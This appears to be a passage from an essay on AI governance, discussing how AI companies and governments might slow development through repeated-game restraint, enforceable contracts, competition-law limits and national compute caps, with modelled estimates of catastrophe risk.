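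### Repeated dealings between companies

Companies may be able to slow down without reading each other's code, even though they cannot station troops beside each other's data centres. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms, the threat of future racing sustains a slower pace now.

That kind of restraint also weakens as power shifts. Suppose growing computing power raises from 10% to 50% the chance that a single defection ends the contest for good. By the first section's formula, each side must value next year's payoff at least 67% as much as this year's to keep cooperating, up from 37%. A collapse that everyone can foresee may come early. If both firms know they will race in 2030 whatever happens, the threat of racing in 2030 cannot deter them from racing in 2029. They therefore race in 2029, which removes the threat for 2028, and so on back to the present. An uncertain end date avoids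 this problem because another year of restraint may still follow each one.

Unlike states, firms in the same country can make contracts that a court can enforce. Two AI companies could agree to pay damages for exceeding a limit on automated research, and place the money with a third party in advance. The obligation would remain if either company changed its chief executive.

Competition law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to hold back a dangerous technology. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe construction. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen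 and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case shows that regulators can treat a joint limit on technical progress as a cartel, although the carmakers' agreement held back a safer technology rather than a dangerous one.

An unlawful contract is also a weak commitment, because courts will generally refuse to enforce it. European law voids agreements that restrict competition unless they meet conditions for an exemption, such as giving consumers a fair share of the benefits. American law treats joint research and technical standards more leniently than other agreements between competitors, so a common safety test is easier to defend than a common limit on the pace of development. The exemption that two senators proposed in 2026 would cover sharing information about certain dangers, but companies that wanted to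 agree on a slower pace would still need a clearer legal basis.

### Limits set by one country's law

A government can avoid the problem by imposing the same limit on every company. Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to use at most 20% of their computing power for research and training, down from perhaps half now, and the rest for serving customers. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%. Inspectors would need only a rough idea of what each data centre was doing. He thinks the limit would also slow Chinese developers, who rely heavily on American ideas.

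Gan modelled several such rules for a leading country whose rival keeps racing. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A rule that slowed the leader whenever its monthly risk became too high raised this to 97%, because most of the delay came near the end, when the models were most dangerous, and the follower had time to catch up. A fixed division of computing power (5% for research, 25% for safety and the rest for customers) spread the delay more evenly and cut the risk to 41%. These figures assume that the danger ends once either country finishes. If the follower's project stays dangerous until it also finishes, the risk is 99% when both race and 86% under the fixed division.
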